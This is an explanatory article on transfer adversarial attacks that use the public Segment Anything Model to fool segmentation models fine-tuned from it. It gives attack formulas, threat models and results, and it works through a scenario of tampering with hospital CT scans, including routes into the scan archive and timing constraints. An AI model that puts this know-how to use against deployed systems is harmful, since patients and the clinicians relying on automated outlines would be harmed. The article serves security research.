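# Adversarial Attacks That Transfer from the Segment Anything Model to Models Fine-Tuned from It

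## What is the Segment Anything Model, and what do fine-tuned models inherit from it?

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a neural network that outlines objects in images. Meta released it in 2023 together with its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network computes. Other groups have since fine-tuned it, continuing its training on CT scans, satellite photographs or other specialised images until it does a narrower job well. An attacker can use SAM's public weights to compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that disrupts SAM, add the pattern to an image, and submit the image to a fine-tuned model whose own weights are secret. Most of the direct evidence on whether the pattern still works on the fine-tuned model comes from two papers. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack named UMI-GRAT,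 and *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one named VeSCA.

### SAM's parts, sizes and training data

Segmentation means deciding which pixels of an image belong to which object or region. The result for one object is a mask, which marks the object's pixels. Many segmentation models work from a fixed list of categories. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead takes a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a rough mask, and returns a mask of the indicated object without naming it. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) also reports experiments with text prompts but describes them as exploratory. A click on a shirt might mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns three candidate masks for a single click, each with a confidence score.

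The network has three parts. The image encoder is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. SAM rescales and pads each image to 1024 × 1024 pixels, and the patches measure 16 × 16, so there are 64 × 64 of them. The encoder outputs a vector of 256 numbers for each patch position, and the resulting 64 × 64 × 256 grid is the embedding. The prompt encoder turns the click or box into vectors of the same length. The mask decoder combines the prompt vectors with the embedding to produce the mask.

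The image encoder does nearly all the computation. It runs once per image, before any prompt arrives, and the resulting embedding is reused for every prompt. The mask decoder needs less than 1% as much computation as the image encoder. Once the embedding has been computed, the prompt encoder and mask decoder together produce a mask in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

The encoder comes in three sizes, ViT-B (base), ViT-L (large) and ViT-H (huge). ViT-B has around 80 million parameters and ViT-H has 632 million. In tests by Kirillov and colleagues, ViT-H was clearly better than ViT-B but only slightly better than ViT-L. Developers use both ViT-B and ViT-H, so an attacker who computes adversarial examples on one size may be targeting a model built on another.

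SAM's training set, SA-1B, holds 11 million licensed photographs and 1.1 billion masks. Human annotators first produced about ten million masks with the help of early versions of SAM. SAM then generated the masks in the public set from a grid of 32 × 32 points laid over each photograph. To check their quality, professional annotators corrected every mask in 500 images, and 94% of the masks overlapped their corrected version by more than 90%. SAM's Apache 2.0 licence lets companies such as hospital suppliers and mapping firms modify the model and build on it.

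### Ways of building on SAM

The least invasive way to adapt SAM is to leave the image encoder exactly as Meta released it. Grounded SAM, one of the models attacked in the VeSCA experiments, does this and adds a separate detector that turns a text description into boxes. SAM then outlines what is in the boxes. Other developers retrain only the mask decoder. *Rapid Distributed Fine-tuning of a Segmentation Model Onboard Satellites* (2024) does this to save computation, but it starts from MobileSAM, a smaller model whose 5.78-million-parameter encoder imitates SAM's without sharing its weights.

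It is less clear whether an unchanged encoder is good enough for medical images. *How to build the best medical image segmentation algorithm using foundation models* (2024) raises the concern that an encoder trained on natural images may miss what matters in a scan. *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023) tests this directly with SAMed, a model that marks eight abdominal organs in CT scans. Training only the mask decoder and the default prompt gave an average Dice score (an overlap score, 100 being perfect) of 67.95. Adapting the encoder as well raised the average to 81.88 and the score for the pancreas from 44.15 to 72.17.

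SAMed adapts the encoder with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat{W} = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $C_{out}$ rows and $C_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $C_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $C_{in}$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Zhang and Liu set $r$ to 4 and apply the correction to two matrices in every transformer block, the query and value projections, which influence how patches exchange information. ViT-B's internal vectors have 768 entries, so each of these matrices holds 589,824 numbers, while its correction holds 6,144. The corrections across all 12 blocks total about 147,000 numbers, roughly 0.2% of the encoder.

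Adapters are small extra networks attached to a frozen encoder. *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM-Adapter for tasks on which plain SAM does badly, such as finding shadows and camouflaged animals. Each adapter takes the patch embeddings and the image's fine detail (its high-frequency components), passes them through two small layers with a nonlinear function between them, and feeds the result into a layer of the encoder. On a standard shadow dataset, SAM-Adapter reduced the error from plain SAM's 40.51, which is not much better than guessing, to 1.43. The attack papers call the resulting models Shadow-SAM and Camouflaged-SAM. *SAM2-Adapter* (2024) applied the design to SAM 2.

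Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the image encoder. Hetang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction* to build SAM-Road, which turns satellite images into road maps. They dropped SAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder and added two new decoders. One marks roads and intersections, and the other predicts which points on the map connect. They trained the image encoder at a tenth of the new decoders' learning rate, a common way to adapt pre-trained weights without overwriting what they learned in pre-training.

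| Model | Encoder size | Stays as released | Starts from SAM and changes | Trained anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM | varies | All of SAM | Nothing | Nothing in SAM |
| SAMed | ViT-B | Original encoder weights | Mask decoder, default prompt embedding | LoRA matrices |
| SAM-Adapter | ViT-H | Original encoder weights | Mask decoder | Adapters |
| SAM-Road | ViT-B | Nothing | Whole image encoder | Both decoders |

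Xia and colleagues write that developers usually train the prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch, and that the decoders of the victim models in their experiments were "all fully retrained". Chen and colleagues, however, state that SAM-Adapter's decoder starts from SAM's weights, and Zhang and Liu describe their model's decoder as fine-tuned, with a slightly modified output stage. This matters little for an attack on the encoder, but these two victim models inherit more from SAM than Xia and colleagues imply.

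The number of frozen weights doesn't reliably show how much a model inherits from SAM. SAMed adds 0.2% to the encoder and gains 14 Dice points, so its embedding must differ from SAM's in ways that matter for organs. SAM-Road freezes nothing, yet depends heavily on its starting weights. When Hetang and colleagues trained the same ViT-B architecture from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, the F1 score on their city maps (a combined measure of missed and invented roads) was 31.79 instead of 77.23. For an attacker, the relevant quantity is how similarly SAM's encoder and the fine-tuned one respond to the same small change in pixels, which neither the number of shared weights nor the accuracy on clean images measures directly.

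### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much any pixel value may change. Xia and colleagues use a budget of 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. The attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate model, here the public SAM. The victim is the model the attacker wants to fool, here one fine-tuned from SAM. A transfer attack uses the image altered on the surrogate to fool the victim, without using the victim's gradients.

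A gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease some chosen quantity, called the loss. During training, developers adjust weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in a single step: move every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Later versions take many smaller steps:

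$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $J$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clip operation moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In attacks on SAM, the loss is usually the distance between the embeddings of the clean and altered images, so the attacker needs no labels or knowledge of the victim's task.

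With a budget of 10, a pixel value that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 110 to 130. If the step size is 2 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value reaches 130 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 132, but clipping returns it to 130. Xia and colleagues run ten steps, so a pixel can reach the edge of its budget after five and still move back in the remaining five if the gradient changes sign.

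Repeated steps have a drawback that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set out to fix. An iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient so closely that it exploits quirks of that one model, and the result transfers poorly. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, steps along a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

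The fraction divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because its scale varies a good deal from step to step. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep, and at zero the method reduces to the plain iterative attack. (Dong and colleagues set the step to the budget divided by the number of steps, which makes clipping unnecessary. With a step of 2 and ten steps, as in the SAM experiments, it is needed.)

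Suppose the same pixel has scaled gradients of 3, 2, −1 and −6, in some small unit, over four steps. The plain attack follows the sign of each gradient, so the pixel's value becomes 122, 124, 122 and then 120, where it started. MI-FGSM with $\mu$ equal to 1 follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4 and then −2, so the value becomes 122, 124, 126 and then 124. The total stays positive after the small negative gradient at the third step, so the pixel changes direction only after the large one at the fourth.

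Adding momentum to the iterative attack more than doubled its transfer rate. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on one image classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. The single-step attack fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, the plain iterative attack on 22.8%, and the iterative attack with momentum on 48.8%. Both iterative attacks fooled Inception v3, the surrogate, on 100% of images. However, both classifiers had learned the same task on ImageNet. A model fine-tuned from SAM starts from SAM's weights, but it usually has a different task and different training data.

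### The scores in the attack experiments

Some of the scores in these experiments fall when an attack succeeds and others rise.

| Score | What it measures | Damage appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | Twice the overlap of predicted and true mask, divided by the sum of their areas | A fall |
| Hausdorff distance | The largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other | A rise |
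| Mean intersection over union (mIoU) | Overlap divided by the combined area of the two masks, averaged over masks | A fall |
| Balanced error rate (BER) | Average of two error rates, one for pixels inside the target region and one for pixels outside it; 0 is perfect, 50 is chance | A rise |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average difference per pixel between the predicted and true maps, both on a scale from 0 to 1 | A rise |
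| Structure measure | Similarity in layout, compared both for the object as a whole and region by region; 1 is perfect | A fall |
| Recall | Share of what is really there that the model finds | A fall |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | Precision (the share of detections that are correct) averaged over levels of recall, then over categories or overlap thresholds | A fall |

Dice and intersection over union both measure how much two masks overlap, but on different scales. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 50 have a Dice score of 50% and an intersection over union of 33%, so a ten-point drop in one is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in the other. Hausdorff distance depends on the single worst point, so one stray blob far from the organ can raise it while barely changing Dice.

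Shadow detection is scored by balanced error rate (BER) because shadows often cover little of an image. If they cover 10%, a model that never marks shadow is right on 90% of pixels, but its BER is 50, the average of 100% error on shadow pixels and 0% on the rest. Xia and colleagues expand BER as "bit error rate", a telecommunications measure, while Chen and colleagues, who created the shadow model, give the correct name. Xia and colleagues also call the structure measure "structural similarity", which is a different score for comparing images.

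Mean absolute error has no such correction for size. If a hidden animal fills 10% of the picture, a blank mask has an error of only 0.10, while a mask over the whole picture has an error of 0.90. A large rise therefore tends to mean that the model is marking background as animal, rather than missing the animal altogether.

For SAM-Road, recall measures how much of the road network the model recovers, rather than how many pixels. The TOPO test samples points on the true map, matches them to points on the predicted map, and compares the roads reachable from each. It penalizes false breaks heavily. Hetang and colleagues report a recall of 67.69% on their city images and 70.97% on a second dataset, so by this measure SAM-Road misses about 30% of the network even without an attack.

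## What does the attacker need to know about the fine-tuned model?

For the two main attacks, the attacker needs SAM's public weights and a copy of the image that the fine-tuned model will process. They do not need the fine-tuned model's weights, its training data or any chance to try it out. But the experiments make other assumptions, a few of which a real attacker might find hard to meet.

### The threat model

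Xia and colleagues define the attack as follows:

$$\max_{\delta_s \in B_\epsilon} \; L_\tau\big(f_{\phi_\tau}(x_\tau),\; f_{\phi_\tau}(x_\tau + \delta_s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_s = AT(f_{\phi_s}, x_\tau), \;\; D_\tau \text{ private}$$

The subscript $\tau$ (tau) marks what belongs to the victim's task, and $s$ marks what comes from SAM.

| Symbol | Meaning | Does the attacker have it? |
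|---|---|---|
| $x_\tau$ | The clean image that the victim will process | Yes |
| $f_{\phi_s}$ | The public SAM, with weights $\phi_s$ | Yes |
| $AT$ | The attack procedure, which turns SAM and an image into a perturbation | Yes, the attacker chooses it |
| $\delta_s$ | The perturbation | Yes, as the output of the procedure |
| $B_\epsilon$ | All perturbations within the budget $\epsilon$ | Yes |
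| $f_{\phi_\tau}$ | The victim, with weights $\phi_\tau$ | No |
| $L_\tau$ | A measure of how far apart the victim's two outputs are | No |
| $D_\tau$ | The victim's fine-tuning data | No |

The attacker cannot evaluate the quantity that the formula maximises, because it depends on the victim model. There is also little left to maximise once the attacker has chosen a procedure and an image, since these determine the perturbation. Xia and colleagues therefore restate the problem as finding the procedure that does the most damage on average across images from the victim's dataset. Measuring that average still requires access to the victim model, so in practice the attacker maximises the embedding distance on SAM instead.

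The loss rises with any change in the victim's output, even one that corrects a mistake, so the researchers score the victims against the true masks. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker wants to change the output but does not choose what it becomes.

### What the attacker can do without

The attacker doesn't need any of the fine-tuned model's weights, including those of a decoder that the developers trained from scratch. The attacker also doesn't need the user's prompts or the correct masks.

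The definition treats the victim's training data as private, but in the experiments this is a restriction the researchers chose. SAMed's abdominal CT scans come from the Synapse collection, which researchers can download after signing up on its website, according to the notes to Miszkurka, Bouzid and Höppe's segmentation project. An attacker with those scans could fine-tune SAM in the same way and compute the perturbation on the copy. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a closely matched surrogate would solve the attacker's problem, but they don't pursue this option because a real victim's data may be unavailable. Even then, the attacker could fine-tune SAM on public scans of the same organs. Neither of the two main papers tests this, so it is unclear how much protection private data gives.

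In some other attacks, the attacker sends the victim model many slightly different images and watches how its outputs change. Xia and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of queries, which makes it slow and easy to notice. A transfer attack needs no queries, so it leaves no record of failed attempts, but the attacker gets no feedback and may never learn whether it worked.

A third attack makes similar assumptions. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks on Weak Block of SAM Downstream Models*, use feature similarity to find the most fragile module in SAM's encoder and concentrate the attack there. They report large drops in the performance of models fine-tuned for medical, shadow and camouflaged-object segmentation, without using any details of the fine-tuning.

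### What the experiments still grant

Both main attacks start from the exact image that the victim will process, which is an input to both the procedure in the definition above and the algorithm in Qin and colleagues' supplement. A real attacker would have to see the image first, compute a perturbation for it and substitute the altered version before the victim reads it. UMI-GRAT computes the perturbation fairly quickly, taking 0.36 seconds for a 512 × 512 image with a ViT-B encoder and one high-end consumer graphics card, not counting the time to prepare a general-purpose starting pattern in advance.

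The attacker also knows that the victim model was fine-tuned from SAM. Someone who only suspected this could still try the attack with little effort, but would need some access to the victim's outputs to find out whether the guess was right.

It is less clear whether the attacker knows the size of the victim's encoder. Xia and colleagues attack a ViT-B medical model and ViT-H shadow and camouflage models, but describe the surrogate in their main results only as "the open-sourced SAM". They prepared the starting pattern on ViT-H and measured running times on ViT-B, so these details don't show which size they used for the attacks themselves. Qin and colleagues do not name a size either. The front page of their code repository, Seveone's *SAM_VeSCA*, did not give one in February 2026, when it showed two commits and a note that the code would be tidied up soon.

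If Xia and colleagues matched the surrogate's encoder size to each victim's, they gave the attacker useful information. If they used ViT-H throughout, their medical experiment was a harder test than it appears, because the perturbation had to transfer to a smaller encoder as well as to a new task. *Unsegment Anything* (2024), which attacks SAM itself, reports significantly better results when the surrogate includes an encoder of the victim's size. Computing the attack on ViT-B and ViT-L together also worked considerably better than using ViT-B alone, so an attacker who didn't know the victim's size could combine several sizes.

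Qin and colleagues feed the altered images directly into the victim models. In a deployed system, other software may resize, crop, compress or rescale an image before the model receives it, and any of these steps could weaken the attacker's perturbation.

VeSCA had one more advantage. Qin and colleagues chose settings such as the number of iterations by measuring the shadow detector's error on ISTD, a shadow dataset on which they also report one of their main results. A real attacker could not see that error, but could tune the settings on their own model fine-tuned from SAM and hope that they worked on the victim too. The results on the paper's other datasets are a fairer guide to how well that might work, since the tuning did not use them.

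### Four levels of knowledge

An attacker who does not have the image has to use a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern applied to every image. *DarkSAM* (2024), which attacks SAM this way, divides universal attacks into those that rely on data from the target dataset and those that do not. Such data is easy to get for SAM, because its training photographs are public, but an attacker targeting a model fine-tuned on private images would have to build the pattern from other images.

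A universal pattern is harder to make than one fitted to a single image. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) first extended an earlier attack on SAM from one image to many, with unsatisfactory results. Contrastive learning, which trains the features of chosen pairs to be more alike and those of other pairs to be less alike, worked better. The most effective pairs matched the pattern alone with the same pattern laid over a natural image. Training on these pairs tends to produce a pattern that dominates the features of any image beneath it.

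| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the victim | Exact gradients of the victim's own loss | Attacking the public SAM with its own gradients |
| A surrogate trained for the same task | Gradients of a similar model | The attack computed on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 |
| The public parent encoder and the image | A perturbation fitted to that image with SAM's gradients | UMI-GRAT and VeSCA |
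| The public parent encoder without the image | One universal perturbation | *DarkSAM*, against SAM itself |

The order of the middle two rows is unsettled because one surrogate shares the victim's task and the other shares its starting weights. Xia and colleagues and Qin and colleagues use SAM as the surrogate for every method they compare, so their results cannot show which kind of similarity helps more.

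There is also little evidence on what a universal perturbation does to models fine-tuned from SAM. UMI-GRAT starts from a universal perturbation, but Xia and colleagues always refine it on the victim's image and do not report its effect alone. The closest recent results are for SAM 3, a later version that can find every instance of a concept named in a prompt. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), a pattern trained on the SA-CO dataset reduced mean intersection over union on that dataset's images from 78.42% to 3.96%. The pattern also substantially degraded segmentation on other datasets, a test closer to the situation of an attacker who has never seen the victim's images.

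*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) trains a pattern on still images and adds it to video. Altering only the first frame of a clip lowered mask average precision on the later frames by 4.00 points. The paper also tests a pattern trained on SAM 3 against SAM 3.1, without using the newer model's gradients. However, SAM 3.1 is a new release of the same general-purpose model, and a hospital's fine-tuned model could differ from its parent in other ways.

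### A hospital model fine-tuned on private CT scans

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes SAM on its own abdominal CT scans to outline organs automatically, and releases neither the weights nor the scans. How much an outsider could learn about the model depends mostly on what its developers publish. The SAMed paper by Zhang and Liu, for example, gives the parent model, the encoder size, the rank and position of the LoRA corrections, the dataset and the image sizes. That is more than the UMI-GRAT attack requires. If the hospital buys its model from a supplier, the model card (a public description of a model's purpose, data and limits) may name SAM as the parent.

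An attacker can learn less from the licence. Apache 2.0 requires a supplier that distributes a modified SAM to include the licence text and mark the files it changed. The hospital might learn from this where the model came from, but the public would not. A hospital that fine-tunes SAM only for its own use distributes nothing, so the licence does not require it to disclose anything.

Getting the altered scan to the model is probably harder than identifying the parent model. The scanner's workstation sends each scan over the hospital network to a central archive called a PACS server, and radiologists' computers retrieve it from there. If the segmentation model also gets its scans from the archive, the attacker must alter the scan in the archive or on the way to or from it.

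*CT-GAN* (2019) provides evidence that an attacker can do this. It reports a test in which an interception device, covertly connected to a real CT scanner in a hospital, captured a scan of a medical dummy. It also describes routes through malware on the archive server or a radiologist's computer, and through DVDs that patients bring from elsewhere. A generative neural network added lung cancers to scans and removed them, and a leading screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. However, those alterations changed the visible anatomy to suggest a chosen diagnosis rather than adding faint perturbations. There is no known case of anyone inserting a perturbation computed on SAM into a hospital's scans, and neither of the two main attack papers tests it.

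Preparing the scan for the model creates a further obstacle. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, in which water is 0 and air is −1000. Miszkurka and colleagues describe clipping the Synapse scans' values to the range from −125 to 275, then rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale then corresponds to about 16 Hounsfield units. Inside most soft tissue, an attacker could make that change directly in the stored scan. Air is far below the range, so raising its final pixel value by 10 would mean changing the stored value from −1000 to about −109, which is a large change. A perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere in the model's input may therefore be impossible to hide in the original file.

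Resizing may also weaken the attack. The original Synapse slices measure 512 × 512 pixels, but Zhang and Liu start from 224 × 224 versions and enlarge them to 512 × 512 for SAMed. The smaller versions have about a fifth as many pixels, so fine detail in a perturbation added to the original slice could disappear. A published description of the preprocessing is therefore valuable to an attacker, who could include these steps when computing the perturbation.

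The attacker may also have little time. *CT-GAN* warns that a radiologist may examine a scan immediately after the scanner takes it. Synapse scans contain 85 to 198 slices, so at 0.36 seconds per slice UMI-GRAT would take roughly 30 to 70 seconds per scan. That assumes a powerful graphics card, which a small interception device would not have. A universal perturbation would need almost no computation during the attack, since the device would only add a fixed pattern, but its effect on models like this one is largely untested.

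Someone with this much access could delete or corrupt the scans. A faint perturbation would mainly suit an attacker who wanted the scans to look normal to radiologists while the software failed. The attacker cannot control which wrong outline the software produces, so the error might be obvious to anyone who looked at it. The risk is greater if other software uses the outlines, for example to calculate an organ's volume, before anyone checks them.

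## Why do attacks aim at the image encoder and not at the predicted masks?

The first attacks on SAM targeted its predicted masks, since these are what users want. Within months, researchers were targeting the image encoder instead, so that one altered image would work for every prompt. Targeting the encoder also suits attacks on fine-tuned models, because their decoders often differ from SAM's.

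### Removing the mask for a chosen prompt

SAM's mask decoder gives every pixel a score, and the pixels with positive scores form the mask. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, lowered these scores until the mask disappeared. Their attack solves

$$\min_{\delta \in B_\epsilon} \; \lVert \max\big(S_p(x+\delta),\, -10\big) + 10 \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $S_p$ is the grid of scores that SAM outputs for prompt $p$. The value −10 is a typical score for background. A pixel with a score of 6 adds 16², or 256, to the loss, and a pixel with a score of −4 adds 36. A pixel with a score of −15 adds nothing, because the maximum replaces its score with −10. Without this cut-off, the attack would needlessly raise that pixel's score back toward −10.

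Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between SAM's masks before and after the attack, so the score without an attack is 100%. With a budget of 8 and ten steps of the plain iterative attack, the overlap fell to 4.87%. Without the cut-off it fell only to 16.39%, and a single-step attack reduced it only to 48.07%. Variants of the attack could also spread a mask over the whole image, move it, or produce the outline of a cow on a photograph of a dog.

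All of this assumes the attacker has SAM's weights and knows where the user will click. When Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation for one point and then prompted SAM with another, the overlap was 42.34%. Computing it for 100 points at once reduced the overlap at other points to 12.47%, and using 400 points reduced it to 9.71%. A perturbation computed on an ImageNet classifier removed some of SAM's masks, but many remained.

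### Why the perturbation overfits to the prompt

SAM normally draws its mask around the point the user clicks, so a perturbation computed for that point mostly affects the scores nearby. Zhang and colleagues offer this as the reason for the poor transfer between prompts. The decoder's part in it is easier to see in the gradient. If $z$ is the embedding and $J$ is the attack's loss, the chain rule gives

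$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial S_p}{\partial z}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{S_p} J$$

The factor $\partial z / \partial x$ describes how pixel changes move the embedding, and it depends only on the image and the encoder. $\partial S_p / \partial z$ describes how the embedding affects the scores, and it also depends on the prompt and the decoder. A different prompt or a retrained decoder therefore changes the direction in which the attacker should move the pixels. An attack on the embedding alone leaves out $\partial S_p / \partial z$, so its direction doesn't depend on the prompt or the decoder.

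*Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023) found that optimising an attack over more point prompts made it stronger at unseen points but weaker at the points it used. The attack tried to make SAM's mask for one image match its mask for a second image chosen by the attacker, so here a higher overlap means a stronger attack. Optimising over 100 points gave an overlap of 57.57% at those points and 47.03% at 64 others. The trade-off suggests that different prompts require conflicting changes to the pixels.

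Zheng and colleagues then dropped the prompts and the decoder and made the first image's embedding resemble the second's. The overlap rose to 75.71%, well above the overlap from the prompt-based attack, even at the 100 points that attack used. SAM's decoder receives the image only as an embedding, so two images with identical embeddings get the same masks for any given prompt.

### Pushing the embedding away from its clean value

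Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked the encoder without a second image. They looked for the perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\delta \in B_\epsilon} \; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder. The expectation is that an embedding far from the original will be of little use to the decoder, whatever the prompt. (At the clean image the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient is zero too. The attack therefore has to start from some other point, such as the image plus a little random noise.)

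Croce and Hein tested this on the ViT-H version of SAM, using 589 objects in 100 images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. SAM received one click per object. The table gives SAM's mIoU against the annotated masks, in per cent, for perturbations fitted to each image and for a universal perturbation computed from 100 other images.

| Budget (0 to 255 scale) | Fitted to each image | Universal |
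|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

Changing each pixel by one brightness level, a tenth of the budget in the experiments on fine-tuned models, ruined most masks. However, the attack ran for 100 steps rather than ten, and the surrogate and the victim were the same model. The universal perturbation had almost no effect at a budget of 1 but was nearly as effective as the fitted ones at 8.

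The same altered images also worked with other prompts. Adding more clicks generally did not bring the correct mask back. The main exception among box prompts was a box around the entire image, for which the attack could not completely erase the correct mask.

SAM was more resistant in an optional mode that cuts the image into several crops and encodes each separately. It still segmented some objects, especially small ones. Croce and Hein suspect that the perturbation works as a whole and that a crop contains too little of it. They recovered much of the effect by computing about 80% of the attack's steps on random crops.

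### Pulling the embedding towards another image

The distance objective rewards large movement in any direction. That may be enough when the attacker has the victim's own encoder. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) found in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* that direction matters more when the victim's encoder is different.

Lu and colleagues compared an existing attack that pushes features away from their clean values with one that pulls them towards the features of a second image. Both changed the surrogate's features considerably. On another model with a similar design and training data, the pushing attack hardly changed the features, while the pulling attack changed them about as much as on the surrogate. Lu and colleagues suggest that pushing can produce features unlike those of any natural image, and that these have no consistent effect on another model. The features of a real image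 are more likely to correspond to something in both models.

The UAD attack makes its second image by distorting the first. It moves pixels around, combining several distortions to create a version with a very different structure. One penalty keeps the movement locally smooth, so that textures and parts of objects stay recognisable. Another favours distorted images whose embeddings can be approached by adding a small perturbation to the first image. UAD estimates how closely they can be approached by running a four-step trial attack each time it adjusts the distortion.

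Once it has the distorted image $\hat{x}$, UAD solves

$$\min_{\delta \in B_\epsilon} \; d\big(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(\hat{x})\big) - d\big(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(x)\big)$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The perturbation therefore pulls the embedding towards the distorted image and pushes it away from the original. Lu and colleagues meant this as protection: people could treat their photographs or artwork before publishing them, so that others could not easily cut objects out.

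In a test on 1,000 SA-1B images with 98,875 masks, every attack used the ViT-B version of SAM as its surrogate and had a budget of 8. On that same model, Attack-SAM with many prompts lowered mIoU to 68.07%. Two attacks that push features away lowered it to about 63%, three that pull them towards another image lowered it to about 61%, and UAD lowered it to 51.53%. The order was much the same on larger versions of SAM, though every attack was less effective on them.

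Momentum did not help, although it had more than doubled transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Adding it to UAD weakened the attack, raising the mIoU that remained afterward to 55.99%, and Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's transfer to SAM models of other sizes.

The overlap figures in these papers are hard to reconcile. Attack-SAM with 400 points left an overlap of 9.71% in Zhang and colleagues' test, far below the 68.07% in Lu and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues compared the altered masks with SAM's own clean masks and used only points, whereas Lu and colleagues compared them with annotated masks and used both points and boxes. Croce and Hein's pushing attack left 7.33% at the same budget, but with more steps, a different encoder size and smaller images. I trust the rankings within each test more than comparisons between tests, although even the rankings depend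 on how well each group ran the other groups' attacks.

### DarkSAM and the return to outputs

The universal attack in *DarkSAM* still targets the predicted masks, using a loss built on SAM's mask scores. For each training image, the attacker gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into one foreground region. The loss pushes scores inside this region towards −1 and scores outside it towards +1, so that SAM labels objects as background and background as objects. A smaller loss term, which compares the clean and altered images without using SAM, encourages changes to fine texture and limits changes to broad shapes.

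The paper calls the attack prompt-free because the attacker doesn't need to know the user's prompt. The attacker still uses prompts and SAM's decoder to compute the pattern, whereas Croce and Hein's universal attack uses neither.

DarkSAM uses a separate pattern for each type of prompt. With 100 training images and a budget of 10, it reduced mIoU on unseen SA-1B images from 77.21% to 0.14% for point prompts and from 89.41% to 5.19% for box prompts. The patterns depend on the type of prompt used to train them. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a pattern trained with box prompts reduced the mIoU for box prompts by 76.03 percentage points, while one trained with point prompts reduced it by 25.27. Using more than ten prompts per image weakened the attack, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that prompts conflict.

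*DarkSAM* also tests a universal version of Attack-SAM, which lowered the SA-1B score with point prompts by 9.54 points, compared with 77.07 for DarkSAM. Both attacks use mask scores, so the choice between masks and embeddings cannot explain the gap. On ADE20K, DarkSAM reduced mIoU from 65.39% to 0.43%, while Croce and Hein's universal attack on the encoder reduced it from 59.86% to 11.24%. DarkSAM had a slightly larger perturbation budget and attacked a smaller encoder, so this comparison doesn't settle which target is better, but it gives no reason to think that masks are the weaker target for a universal attack on SAM itself.

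Recent attacks on SAM 3 also use its outputs. SAM 3 has a detector that scores how likely the prompted object is to be present. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* ran three earlier attacks on SAM 3 and found that the masks got worse as the detector's confidence fell. The paper also argues that attacks on features weaken when prompts carry more information. Its own attack pushes the detector's scores towards a negative value under text, point and box prompts, much as Attack-SAM did with mask scores. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* says its pattern exploits these presence scores, the shapes of the masks and the shared image features. Both papers attack SAM 3 or close relatives of it. A developer who fine-tuned SAM 3's encoder and discarded the detector would remove part of what these attacks target.

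### What a fine-tuned model keeps

A model fine-tuned from SAM may have neither SAM's decoder nor its prompts, as with SAM-Road. An attack optimised for a click prompt on SAM would be designed for an input that such a model never receives. The image encoder is the part most likely to be kept, unchanged or with modest adjustments, so Xia and colleagues compute their attack on the encoder alone.

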